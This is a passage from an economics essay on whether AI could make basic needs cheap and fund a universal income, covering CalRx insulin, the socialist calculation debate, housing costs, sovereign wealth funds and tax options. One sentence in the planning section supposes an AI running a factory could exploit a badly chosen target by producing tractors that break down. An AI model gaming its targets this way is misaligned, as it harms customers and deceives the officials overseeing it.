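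CalRx insulin pens reached pharmacies on 1 January 2026. CalRx's *Low-cost, biosimilar insulin for all Californians who need it* describes the pens as a "white label" product, which the state and Civica launched with the manufacturer Biocon Biologics while Civica continues to develop its own insulin. Pharmacies pay $45 for a pack of five pens and should charge patients no more than $55. According to the state, most popular brands cost $89 to $411 before retail markups and discounts, KFF Health News reports in *Newsom Promotes Affordable Insulin*.

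The low price has not made CalRx insulin popular yet. In seven months the state distributed more than 120,000 packs, but it does not know how many reached patients. If a patient uses a pack every six weeks, that is enough for about 24,000 people. Nearly 3.7 million adults in California have diagnosed diabetes, although most do not take insulin. A pharmacist in Sacramento told KFF Health News that she had never heard of CalRx insulin, even though it could have replaced a brand that was on back order for about two weeks. In January, CalRx's patient advisory council (2026) identified low awareness among patients and doctors as the main challenge.

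Insurance is another obstacle. Many insured patients pay little for a branded drug, since manufacturers and the firms that manage drug benefits have capped some monthly charges at $35. These patients have no reason to switch to CalRx unless their insurer covers it, and only four insurers had agreed to do so by August. Uninsured patients may save hundreds of dollars. But California can't easily claim to have forced the big companies to cut prices, because insulin prices had already fallen for other reasons.

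Insulin has been in use for a century, so no new invention was needed. Most of the time went into developing an approved copy, finding a manufacturer and persuading pharmacies to stock it. AI might speed up parts of this, but a state that owned an excellent model would still have had to do all of it.

### The socialist calculation debate

California could tell that $55 was a low price for insulin because other companies sold it too. It could also compare the cost of building a factory with the cost of buying from Biocon. If the state owned every factory in the economy, it might not be able to make such comparisons, a problem economists have argued about for a century.

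The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). Suppose planners can build a bridge with 1,000 tonnes of steel or with 5,000 tonnes of concrete and more labour. In a market economy, they would add up the prices and choose the cheaper design. Steel has a price because many owners and buyers bargain over it. If the state owns all the steel, nobody bargains, so the planners have no price to show whether the steel would be more useful in a hospital, and they cannot tell which design wastes less.

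The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37) that planners could set the prices themselves. People would still choose their jobs and what to buy in shops. A planning board would announce prices for steel, machines and other inputs, and would tell managers to use the cheapest methods and expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. If steel ran short, the board would raise its price, and if steel piled up, the board would lower it. In symbols:

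new price = old price + *a* × (demand − supply),

where *a* is a positive number that determines how fast the board reacts. Lange argued that private markets find their prices by much the same trial and error.

Friedrich Hayek, a student of Mises's ideas, thought this was a misunderstanding of what prices do. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) uses the example of tin. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Each manufacturer knows something no statistician does, such as which machine can work with another metal or which customer will accept a delay. The price lets them act on that knowledge without reporting it to anyone.

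Hayek had also objected to Lange directly. He argued that a board can set a price for standard steel, but many goods are one-off orders for a particular place and week. And managers cannot follow a rule to use the cheapest method, because often nobody knows which method is cheapest until a competitor finds it.

Lange returned to the subject in the 1960s and said a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. In the early 1990s the economist Allin Cottrell and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott worked out how planners might do this for a whole economy.

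Suppose households want 100 units of electricity. Each unit requires 0.2 units of steel, and each unit of steel requires 0.5 units of electricity. The planners first need 20 units of steel, which takes 10 more units of electricity, which takes 2 more units of steel, and so on. The amounts shrink quickly, and the totals settle at about 111 units of electricity and 22 of steel. For any number of products, the rule is:

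*x* = *y* + *Ay* + *A*²*y* + *A*³*y* + …

Here *y* lists what people want to consume, *A* lists how much of each input every product requires, and *x* lists how much of everything the economy must produce.

The standard textbook method for solving such equations needs about *n*³/3 calculations for *n* products. With ten million products, a computer that did ten billion calculations a second would take about a thousand years. Cottrell and Cockshott point out that most products have few direct inputs. If each product has 100 inputs, one round of the sum takes a billion calculations, and fifty rounds would take the same computer about five seconds.

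To decide what to produce, planners would count the hours of labour needed to make each product, including the labour in its inputs. Shops would set prices at the level that sold all their stock. If shirts that took two hours to make sold for the equivalent of three hours of labour, planners would order more shirts.

### What AI would and would not solve

Computing power is the easiest of the planners' problems. Cottrell and Cockshott's calculation does not need AI. Real planning is harder because planners must also choose among many ways to make each product, and the best choice for one affects all the others. Still, good approximate answers seem within reach with the machines that now train AI models.

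Their unit of account, labour time, would work less well under full automation. A shirt and a hospital scanner would both take zero hours of labour, so planners could no longer use labour time to compare the resources each required. They would need a measure that reflected scarce land, energy and chips. A computer can calculate such values as part of an optimal plan, but only if it has data on what every machine can do and how much people want each product.

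AI reduces this knowledge problem but does not remove it. Large retailers already use sensors and sales records to track what is on their shelves, and a personal AI agent could ask someone what she wants and pass the answer to planners. AI could also put into words some of the know-how that Hayek thought no official could collect. But a person may not know how much she would give up for a larger flat until she has to choose, and answering a survey does not require her to give anything up. Sensors also cannot record demand for a product that nobody has invented. Private firms could use AI too, to offer more varied goods that change faster, which would give planners more to track.

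The incentive problem is that people may have reason to lie to planners. Suppose a factory can make 100 tractors a year and its manager earns a bonus for beating the plan. If he reports a capacity of 80 and makes 84, he gets the bonus. If he reports 100, he risks missing the target, and next year's plan may be higher still. Soviet managers hid capacity and hoarded materials for this reason, and faster computers would not have corrected the false figures they reported.

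Full automation would remove the manager and his bonus. An AI system that ran the factory might report accurately, but it could also exploit a badly chosen target, for instance by making many tractors that break down. Officials would still choose the targets, and they might prefer projects that please their allies or hide their own mistakes. A state that owns all the factories can also go on making bad tractors, because it has no rivals to lose customers to.

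These objections are much stronger against an economy without markets than against UBS. Mises himself accepted that a state enterprise surrounded by private ones can calculate, because it can use their prices. A city that runs free buses can look up the price of a bus and a driver's wage.

Making buses free removes the information that fares provide. A full bus then shows that people want to travel, but not whether they would give up anything else to do so. A free chatbot has the same problem if it treats a student's idle question and a patient's urgent one alike. Public services usually deal with this through waiting lists, priority for urgent cases and limits on use. AI could help sort the requests, but somebody would still have to decide whose need came first.

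## Which basic needs AI can make cheaper

Governments don't need to ration free services as strictly when they cost little to provide. Some people who build AI expect it to make necessities so cheap that guaranteeing them will be easy.

### The promise of abundance

*Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) is the best-known version of this argument. The title refers to computer chips, which for decades doubled in power for the same price about every two years. Altman argued that labour is the main cost at many levels of the supply chain, so AI that does the work will lower prices at each level. In his example, if robots build a house on land you already own, using solar power and materials from the site, the house costs little more than the rent of the robots, and that rent would be lower if other robots made them. He imagined housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every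 two years for decades. At that rate, a $400,000 home would cost about $390 after twenty years.

Elon Musk goes further. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum that AI and robotics were "the path to abundance for all", Fortune (2026) reported. NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"* adds that he expects the world to produce several orders of magnitude more than it does today. (A penthouse is an odd choice of example, since a tower has only one top floor.)

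Altman's example leaves out the cost of the land, though he recognizes that land is different. His 2021 essay proposed taxing it partly because its supply is fixed, and he expected its value to rise faster as AI spread. In *Three Observations* (2025), he predicted that many goods would become much cheaper while land might become much more expensive. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that housing "just looks super hard". He said he would be very disappointed if food were not cheaper within a decade, and he would bet on cheaper health care too. Cowen expected people to spend more on health care because they would live longer and have more treatments to buy.

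### What households pay for

The average American household spent $81,905 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). The table shows the main necessities and what their prices depend on.

| Need | Spending in 2025 | Share of budget | Labour and information | Land, materials, energy and machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | $17,626 | 21.5% | Building, design, permits, repairs | Land, timber, concrete |
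| Food | $10,633 | 13.0% | Picking, processing, cooking, serving | Farmland, fertiliser, fuel, packaging |
| Health care | $6,470 | 7.9% | Diagnosis, nursing, billing, research | Hospitals, scanners, drug ingredients |
| Utilities | $4,931 | 6.0% | Installation, maintenance, planning | Power plants, grids, pipes, fuel |
| Household operations, including childcare and elder care | $2,034 | 2.5% | Nearly all of the care | Rooms and equipment |
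| Education | $1,583 | 1.9% | Teaching, marking, administration | Buildings, computers |

The survey covers only what households pay themselves. Taxpayers fund most schooling, and employers and governments pay for much of health care, so these services cost the country far more than the amounts in the table.

### A house built by robots

Construction accounts for about 60% of the price of a new single-family home in the United States, and labour is about half of that, according to Potter (2025). The National Association of Home Builders' *Cost of Constructing a Home in 2024* (2025) puts construction at 64.4% of the price and the finished lot at only 13.7%.

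Land is a larger part of the value of existing homes, many of which are where people most want to live. *Land Price Appreciation During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), from the Federal Housing Finance Agency, estimates that land made up 39.9% of the value of US single-family homes in 2022. Expensive places, above all in California, raise this figure. In the median county, land's share was about 18%.

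Suppose a $400,000 home is 40% land, 25% materials and 35% labour, and robots cut the labour cost by 90%, from $140,000 to $14,000. The price falls by 31.5%, to $274,000. If the land then goes up by 79%, from $160,000 to about $286,000, the home costs $400,000 again. FHFA found that residential land prices rose by 8% a year between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, the saving would disappear in under eight years.

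Cheaper building can push up the price of land. Suppose a city allows 1,000 new homes a year, and they sell for $400,000 each, the most the 1,000th-highest bidder will pay. If building becomes $126,000 cheaper, competing developers bid $126,000 more for each plot. The landowner gets the whole saving and the buyer still pays $400,000. If the city allowed as many homes as people wanted, developers would have to cut their prices to sell them all.

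Robots would therefore help most where land is cheap and building is easy. Where land is 20% of the price and labour 45%, the price of land would have to triple to cancel the savings from the same 90% cut in labour costs.

History gives some support to the worry about land. *No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) finds that inflation-adjusted house prices in 14 rich countries stayed flat from 1870 until the middle of the twentieth century, then rose strongly. Rising land prices account for about 80% of the post-war boom. In the earlier period, railways kept opening up new places to live, and self-driving cars might do the same. Land prices do not rise everywhere or every year. NAHB's *Median Lot Prices Reach Record Highs in Several U.S. Regions* (2026) puts the median lot price for a new American home at $59,000 in 2025, down from $60,000, although four regions set records.

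AI could also speed up the paperwork for building homes. NAHB's *Home Building Regulatory Cost Burdens Increased 40% from 2021 to 2026* (2026) attributes 26.4% of the price of a new home to regulation. But delay during construction adds less than $2,000 per home, while changes to building codes, which AI cannot repeal, add more than $40,000. NAHB also represents home builders, who have an interest in a high estimate, and some of the rules protect homes from fire.

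### Why the slowest part sets the price

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why some services become more expensive as a country grows richer. Performing a string quartet takes four musicians as long as it did in Beethoven's day, but their pay has to keep up with what they could earn in other jobs.

Suppose a shirt maker and a carer both earn $20 an hour, and the shirt maker produces ten shirts an hour. The labour in each shirt costs $2. New machines then let her make 50 shirts an hour, and wages across the economy double to $40. The labour in each shirt now costs 80 cents, but an hour of care costs $40, because the carer would otherwise leave to make shirts. This is Baumol's cost disease. Someone whose wage has doubled can still buy an hour of care with an hour's pay, but someone on a fixed cash benefit can afford only half as much care as before.

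Cost disease depends on rising wages. If AI pushed millions of office workers into care jobs, carers' pay might fall, which would make care cheaper. Cost disease would disappear under full automation, because machines would provide the care too.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Most products require many tasks, and a shortage in any one of them limits how much can be produced. As AI makes some tasks nearly free, the others come to make up most of the cost. If robots also cut the cost of materials by 90% in the house example, the price would fall by 54% to $184,000, and land would make up 87% of it. Even if labour and materials were free, the house would still cost at least $160,000.

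The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy. A simple case of the production model by Growiec and colleagues is

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*K* + 0.5/*S*),

where *Y* is output, *K* is physical capital and *S* is thinking by people and AI. If both inputs are 100, output is 100. With ten times as much thinking, output rises to 182. With unlimited thinking it reaches only 200, because there are still only 100 units of machines and buildings. Musk's forecast of output several orders of magnitude higher therefore needs vastly more robots, power plants and chips, as well as cleverer software. He might reply that robots will build the robots, which would relax this limit but would not create land in the centre of London.

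### Fields, building sites and care homes

Machines already do most of the work of growing grain. Newer ones often save materials more than labour. Deere, the tractor maker, reported that farmers used its camera-guided sprayers on about five million acres in 2025 and cut their herbicide use there by nearly half.

Cheaper farming has only a small effect on the price of food. The US Department of Agriculture estimates that farmers received about 16 cents of each dollar Americans spent on domestically produced food in 2023, and hired labour is roughly a tenth of farm costs. If robots did all of that work for free, the price of a dollar's worth of food would fall by less than two cents. Fruit prices would fall by more, since people still pick most fruit by hand. Larger savings would have to come from factories, shops, lorries and kitchens, especially as almost two fifths of household food spending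 goes to restaurants and takeaways.

Robots have begun to reach building sites. Contractor (2026) reports that 79% of construction firms in an industry survey used them in some capacity, up from 29% in 2025. The jump may partly reflect who answered the survey, and a firm with one robot that marks out floor plans counts as a user. The firms ranked precision as the main benefit, ahead of labour savings. House builders are further behind. The Home Builders Institute (2025) found that most builders of single-family homes were not using AI at all.

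Predictions about construction robots have been wrong before, or at least early. In 2020, a British company announced that its bricklaying robot could build a house in two weeks (Branson, 2026, *Can robots solve the housing crisis?*). But walls are only one part of a house, and a plumber is still needed. In *Humanoid robots in the construction industry*, McKinsey expects human-shaped robots to support building workers rather than replace them. Researchers in Japan have made one that can install drywall on its own, but they have not tested it widely.

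Robots have so far changed care work more than they have reduced it. Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston's *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025) found that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots ended up with more staff, who stayed longer and spent more of their time on personal contact. Residents had fewer pressure sores and were restrained less often. These changes benefit residents but don't make a place in a home cheaper. Homes that buy robots may also be better managed in other ways, which could explain some of the differences.

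### Medical advice, teaching and electricity

AI can already give medical advice at very little cost per question. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues examined almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their decisions. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but their patients did not report significantly better recoveries.

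Patients who used AI on their own got much less from it. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain written medical scenarios. The AI models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Users often left out important details when they described the scenario to the model. Both studies used models that are now far behind the best, and newer ones may ask better questions.

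Even if expert advice becomes free, as South Korea's public chatbot might make it, a patient with a suspected tumour still needs a scan, an operation and a week of nursing. Cheap diagnosis may raise total spending by finding more illness to treat. Altman hopes AI will discover cheap cures for diseases that now need years of expensive treatment. Such cures would save far more than free advice, but nobody can budget for those savings yet.

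In teaching, the results depend on how students use AI. De Simone and colleagues, in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), tested six weeks of after-school sessions with an AI tutor in Nigeria. Students' English improved by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a large gain for such a short course. But a teacher was present and the comparison group got no extra sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the additional hours. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised alone when both groups later took an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

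Staff pay and benefits make up about four fifths of the running costs of American state schools. Software could replace many lessons, but this would save less than that share suggests, because schools also look after children while their parents work. A class of eight-year-olds would still need an adult in the room.

AI has less room to cut the cost of energy from solar farms, which need few workers once they are running. Most of their cost is equipment, land and interest. AI could do more to lower the price of rooftop solar in the United States, where paperwork, sales and installation account for about two thirds of it. In the short run, AI may make electricity more expensive. Altman told Cowen that energy was the main limit on making more computing power, and data centres buy from the same grids as households.

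### What Singapore gets from owning the land

When cheaper building is not enough, a government can also own the land, as in Singapore, where the state owns about 90% of it. More than three quarters of Singapore's citizens and permanent residents live in flats built by the Housing and Development Board, a public agency, and most of these households own their flat on a 99-year lease.

The government obtained much of the land cheaply. A 1966 law let it force owners to sell land for any public purpose. From 1973 it generally paid no more than the land had been worth in November of that year, however much the price had risen since. It later moved this valuation date to 1986, 1992 and then 1995, and did not go back to paying the full market price until 2007. A country that protects landowners more strongly would have to pay far more, at prices that AI had already pushed up.

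Private developers in the earlier example had to sell their 1,000 homes to the highest bidders. The board can sell new flats below the market price and choose buyers by income, family circumstances and ballot. It can also plan homes, schools and railways together, and the land returns to the state when the lease ends. If robots halve the cost of building, the board can pass the saving on to buyers, because no private landowner can take it by charging more for the land.

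Public ownership does not make land less scarce, though. The board has to buy land from the state at a market value set by the government's chief valuer, and it then sells flats at a discount. The government covers the resulting loss, which was about S$6.8 billion in the year to March 2024. Buyers often wait several years for a new flat, and single people generally cannot buy one before they are 35. After five years or more, owners can sell on the open market, where prices rose by about 50% between 2019 and 2024. The first buyer then keeps much of the discount, and the next buyer pays the market price. Almost a third of the people in Singapore are foreigners without permanent residence, who cannot buy these flats, so the system does not cover every resident.

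A land tax, such as the 2.5% a year that Altman proposed, would let other countries collect some of the rising value of land without buying it. The tax would tend to lower land prices, but it would not require cities to build more homes or determine who gets them.

### Where money works and where it does not

Cash works well when supply can grow to meet extra demand. If every household gets another $100 a month for food, shops can order more rice, and competition between them keeps its price close to what it costs to supply. Cash therefore suits food, clothing and phones, which AI and robots may eventually make cheaper. It also suits ordinary energy bills if governments let companies build enough power plants and grids. But someone who depends on a ventilator at home needs extra help with her larger bill.

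Health care is better provided as a service than as cash, because people's needs are so unequal. One person may need nothing this year while another needs a $200,000 operation, which an equal payment to everyone would not cover. Insurance helps with unequal costs, but patients also find it hard to tell which treatment is worth buying. Long-term care is similar, except that many disabled people prefer to hire their own carers, and a budget based on each person's needs would let them do so. Schools should also be free, since children do not choose how their parents spend a cash payment.

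Housing is the hardest case. If 110 households want to live in a town with 100 homes, giving each household an extra $500 a month lets landlords raise rents, and ten households still can't live there. Cash is enough where builders can easily add homes. In expensive cities, guaranteeing housing requires new construction and public or nonprofit homes at controlled rents, on land the government already owns or can buy at a reasonable price.

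## Whether the money would be enough

A yearly payout of 5% from the $7 trillion fund in Senator Sanders's bill would give each American about $1,030. The federal poverty guideline, which agencies use in deciding who qualifies for many US benefits, is about $16,000 a year for someone living alone and $33,000 for a family of four. The payout would cover about 6% of that amount for someone living alone, or about 12% for a family of four if every member received it.

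### The size of the fund

If each year *n* people receive *p* dollars each and the fund pays out a fraction *d* of its value, the fund has to be worth *n* × *p* / *d*. At a 5% payout, every dollar of yearly spending requires $20 in the fund.

| Yearly payment | Yearly cost | Fund needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,030 to everyone | $350 billion | $7 trillion |
| $12,000 to every adult | $3.2 trillion | $64 trillion |
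| The poverty guideline for every household | $3.3 trillion | $66 trillion |
| $16,000 to everyone | $5.4 trillion | $109 trillion |

Paying by household is cheaper than paying everyone $16,000 because people who live together share rent and heating. But even $64 trillion is more than four times the combined value of the world's sovereign wealth funds, which is just over $15 trillion according to the U.S. Senate summary of the bill. The fund would own only half of each company, so the companies would have to be worth $128 trillion in total.

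The $12,000 payment would cost about 11% of US GDP. American governments already spend roughly a fifth of GDP on pensions, health care and other social programmes, so abolishing these would more than cover it. But a typical retired worker receives about $2,000 a month from Social Security, and the payment would replace that with $1,000. A UBI that kept pensions and public health insurance would be mostly new spending.

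The same $350 billion would fund much larger payments if the government gave it only to the poor. About 36 million Americans were poor by the official measure in 2024, so each could receive about $9,700. A family of four would get nearly $39,000, more than its poverty guideline. In practice the payment would have to shrink gradually as people earned more, which would raise the cost.

### Gross and net cost

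The table shows five people who pay for a $12,000 UBI with an extra 20% tax on their incomes.

| Income | Extra tax | UBI | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |
| $20,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 | +$8,000 |
| $40,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 | +$4,000 |
| $80,000 | $16,000 | $12,000 | −$4,000 |
| $160,000 | $32,000 | $12,000 | −$20,000 |

The gross cost is $60,000, but only $24,000 moves from richer people to poorer ones. Supporters of UBI are right that the net figure better measures the sacrifice. The gross figure still matters, because it determines the tax rate. Everyone in the table keeps 20 cents less of each extra dollar, including the person on $20,000 who gains overall.

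Automation would bring the net cost closer to the gross cost. If one person owned all the machines and received the whole $300,000, the same tax would move $48,000 to the other four.

### High valuations and low profits

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, at $83 each. That price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). In the third quarter it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports. (The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares.)

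Half of Anthropic would be worth $750 billion, and 5% of that is $37.5 billion a year. To pay the fund this much in dividends, Anthropic would have to pay its private shareholders the same amount, for a total of $75 billion. Its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate is $68 billion, so it could not pay the dividend even if its chips, electricity and staff cost nothing.

OpenAI's losses are larger. The Next Web reported in November that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November.

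Young companies often lose money while they expand, so these figures do not prove that the valuations are wrong. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and it blames the later loss mainly on expensive short-term compute contracts. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this is due within a year, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

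But neither company has yet earned the large AI rents that a guarantee would depend on. Anthropic's entire second-quarter operating profit would have come to less than $3 per American. Nolan also reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. This is some evidence for the free-market prediction that competition will pass the gains to customers.

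The Sanders fund would also own a 50% stake in highly profitable companies, such as the chipmaker Nvidia. But much of Nvidia's profit comes from selling chips to AI developers and data-centre owners, some of which pay with investors' money. If investors stopped funding these customers, Nvidia's profits would fall too.

### Living off share sales

A fund whose companies pay small dividends has to sell shares to raise cash. Anthropic's initial public offering raised roughly $81 billion, the most of any such offering, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). To pay out $350 billion a year entirely from share sales, the fund would have to raise more than four times as much as Anthropic did, every year.

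AI shares might find buyers for a while. Stan reports that Sam Altman said demand for them far exceeds supply. But selling shares does not produce food or housing. Buyers hand over money they could have spent or invested elsewhere because they expect profits later, and they will stop buying if those profits never come.

Share prices can also change quickly. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, and closed that day about 13% lower, at just over $97. If the whole fund lost 13%, a payout of 5% of its current value would drop from $1,030 to about $900 per person. The Nasdaq index fell by 78% after the dot-com boom and took until 2015 to regain its peak. A fall that large would cut the payment to about $230.

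A fund can soften such shocks by basing each payout on its average value over several years. Suppose the average covers five years, and the fund is worth $7 trillion for four years and $3.5 trillion in the fifth. The average is $6.3 trillion, so a 5% payout is still $315 billion. That is 9% of what the fund has left, and if prices don't recover, selling assets to cover payouts will shrink it quickly.

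According to the U.S. Senate summary, the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. But the fund would lose as much as the private shareholders, and people who counted on its payments would lose too. The Congressional Research Service mentions a concern that disappointing returns on AI could make a recession more likely. The payments might therefore shrink just as people lost their jobs.

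### How productive AI would have to become

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI must be, relative to pre-AI automation, before the public's share of AI income can fund a transfer. The model assumes that AI creates no new kinds of work, so it is a stress test rather than a forecast.

The government can afford the transfer if

*Θ* × (1 − *c*) × *R* ≥ *b*.

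Here *R* is the share of GDP that goes to automated capital, meaning the machines and software that do tasks without workers. Operating and compliance costs use up a fraction *c* of this income. The public captures a fraction *Θ* (theta) of the rest through taxes, shares or other claims. The cost of the transfer, as a share of GDP, is *b*.

In the model, *R* rises as AI becomes more productive. The transfer becomes affordable when AI's productivity reaches

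*γ** = [*b* / (*Θ*(1 − *c*))]^*σ* × (*Aκ*)^(1 − *σ*) / *a*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | Cost of the transfer | 11% of GDP |
| *Θ* | Share that the public captures | 14.5%, the effective federal tax rate on company profits |
| *c* | Operating and compliance costs | 60%, from estimates of OpenAI's costs |
| *a* | Share of tasks that machines can do | 42% |
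| *σ* | How easily one task can replace another | 0.66 |
| *κ* | Capital stock relative to yearly output | About 3.3 |
| *A* | General productivity | About 1.07 |

Because *σ* is below 1, tasks that machines cannot do hold back the whole economy. *κ* comes from a saving rate of 22%, productivity growth of 1.1% a year and depreciation of 5.6%.

With these values, AI has to become about 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation. If the public captured a third of the income instead of 14.5%, the threshold would fall to 3.2. If it captured all of the income, the threshold would fall to about 1.6. Nayebi concludes that governments gain most by moving from a low share to a moderate one, and that they don't need to nationalise the companies.

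The 5.6 figure, however, depends on automated capital earning more than the whole of GDP, which is impossible. With 14.5% capture and 60% costs, the public receives 5.8% of the income from automated capital, so raising 11% of GDP would require that income to equal 190% of GDP. The formula allows this because it does not cap *R* at 100%.

| Transfer | Income that automated capital must earn at 14.5% capture | At 33% capture |
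|---|---|---|
| 11% of GDP | 190% of GDP (impossible) | 83% of GDP |
| 5% of GDP | 86% of GDP | 38% of GDP |

At the public's current share of AI income, AI could never fund the larger transfer, however capable it became. Even if machines earned all income, the public would have to capture at least 27.5% of it. Nayebi's argument for better tax collection and public claims is therefore stronger than it appears from the published threshold.

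The 60% cost figure may be too pessimistic for a whole economy. When OpenAI pays for compute, the money becomes income for the owners of chips and data centres, whom the government can also tax. With costs of 30% and one-third capture, automated capital would have to earn 48% of GDP to fund the larger transfer.

A more basic weakness is the model's assumption that more capable AI earns a larger share of income. Nayebi gives automated tasks more economic weight as AI improves. The more usual method treats better AI as equivalent to having more machines, which shifts income towards whatever remains scarce. With that method, raising productivity to 5.6 would reduce automated capital's share of GDP from about 14% to about 6%. Nayebi rejects this method because it makes better AI look less important, but its result is close to what Growiec and colleagues expect under partial automation, where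 AI's share of income eventually shrinks towards zero.

The threshold also depends on how much competition AI companies face. With little competition, they earn extra profits that the government can tax. Under Nayebi's assumptions about demand, the threshold falls from 5.6 to about 5.2 with five equal firms, and to about 3.4 with a monopoly. The direction is more believable than the amounts, since the monopoly calculation treats pure profit as equal to the country's entire output. Nayebi warns against reading this as a defence of monopoly. Customers pay for the extra profits through higher prices, which could cancel out a family's larger transfer.

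### When taxes on work shrink

A country would need part of any new revenue just to replace what it loses from wages. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a government could raise by taxing labour. If *s* is the labour share and *e* measures how strongly people cut their work when take-home pay falls, the maximum as a share of output is

*s* / (1 + *es*).

If *e* is 0.5, the government could raise up to 46% of output with a labour share of 60%. With a share of 30%, it could raise up to 26%, about as much as the United States now collects from all taxes, but only by taxing wages at 87%. With a share of 10%, the maximum is under 10%. The economy might have grown a great deal by the time labour's share fell that far, so revenue in dollars could still rise.

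Korinek and Lockwood would move to taxes on consumption as labour becomes less important. A constant consumption tax works like a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. If the tax adds 25% to every price, someone with $1 million in savings can buy only $800,000 worth of goods. She cannot avoid the tax by waiting to spend, because it will be the same next year, so it does not discourage saving. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the returns to capital each year only if consumption taxes could not raise enough, because an annual tax on those returns discourages saving.

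One estimate is that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all current US taxes. Adding a $12,000 UBI, which would cost 11% of GDP, would raise the rate to about 54%. If shops passed on the full tax, the $12,000 would buy only about $7,800 worth of goods at pre-tax prices. Workers would stop paying income tax, but someone who lived entirely on the UBI would gain nothing from that. A government that wanted to guarantee basic needs would therefore have to account for the tax when setting the payment.

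Consumption taxes also miss profits that owners reinvest in more machines. Korinek and Lockwood consider an economy in which AI owns or controls nearly all capital and humans consume little of what it produces. They compare taxation in that economy to harvesting a growing tree. In a simple version, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%.

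If AI capital worth $100 grows by 20% a year before tax, a 4% tax takes $4.80 in the first year and leaves $115.20 to grow. A 20% tax takes $24 but leaves only $96, so the capital shrinks every year. By the tenth year, the lower tax raises more annual revenue. The best rate rises to about 11% if the value people get from extra consumption falls quickly as they get richer, because they then have less reason to wait. But the model has only one representative human, so it doesn't account for families who can't wait ten years for food. A guarantee would have to cover necessities before it left the rest to grow.

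### What to tax

Governments could tax AI directly, or tax something that will remain valuable whether or not AI companies earn large profits. The table shows the rate at which each of five options would raise 11% of US GDP, assuming people don't change their behaviour in response.

| Tax on | Rate needed | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | About 16.5% | Poorer people spend more of their income, so they pay proportionately more |
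| Income from capital | About 33 percentage points on top of current taxes | Owners may invest less or move their capital abroad |
| Land | Even 100% would raise less than half | The base is small, and land is hard to value separately from buildings |
| Robots | Unknown | The tax discourages useful machines, and officials have to define a robot |
| Tokens | Impossible today | The base is tiny, and AI's share of income may shrink |

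The objection to consumption taxes is weaker if everyone receives an equal payment. At a rate of 16.5%, someone who spends $20,000 a year would pay $3,300 and receive $12,000, while someone who spends $200,000 would pay $33,000 and receive the same $12,000.

Unlike capital, land cannot be moved to a country with lower taxes, and taxing it does not reduce the supply. But land is a smaller tax base than capital. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that all natural resources together earn less than 5% of national income. This could change if AI made land much more valuable, as Altman expects.

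A robot tax might slow the replacement of workers. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have argued that such taxes could encourage companies to develop machines that assist workers rather than replace them, though the benefit disappears once labour is worth little. Officials would also have to define a robot and decide, for example, whether a self-checkout counts. Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax the services that robots sell to households, such as cleaning, and to exempt robots that businesses use in production.

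If a bakery pays a tax on the tokens it uses when AI plans its deliveries, the tax raises the price of bread, and a larger bakery with its own chips may avoid it. Taxing only consumers' use of AI solves this but leaves out most business customers. Most of Anthropic's revenue already comes from tokens, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), but the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is about $118 billion, or 0.4% of US GDP. A 10% tax on all of it would raise about $35 per American a year.

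Growiec and colleagues think a token tax could at first reduce inequality more than a general capital tax, because so few people own the AI companies. They expect the effect to fade as income shifts to scarce hardware or scarce workers. A token tax is therefore a reasonable way to raise a little money soon, but not to fund a permanent guarantee.

### When capital can leave

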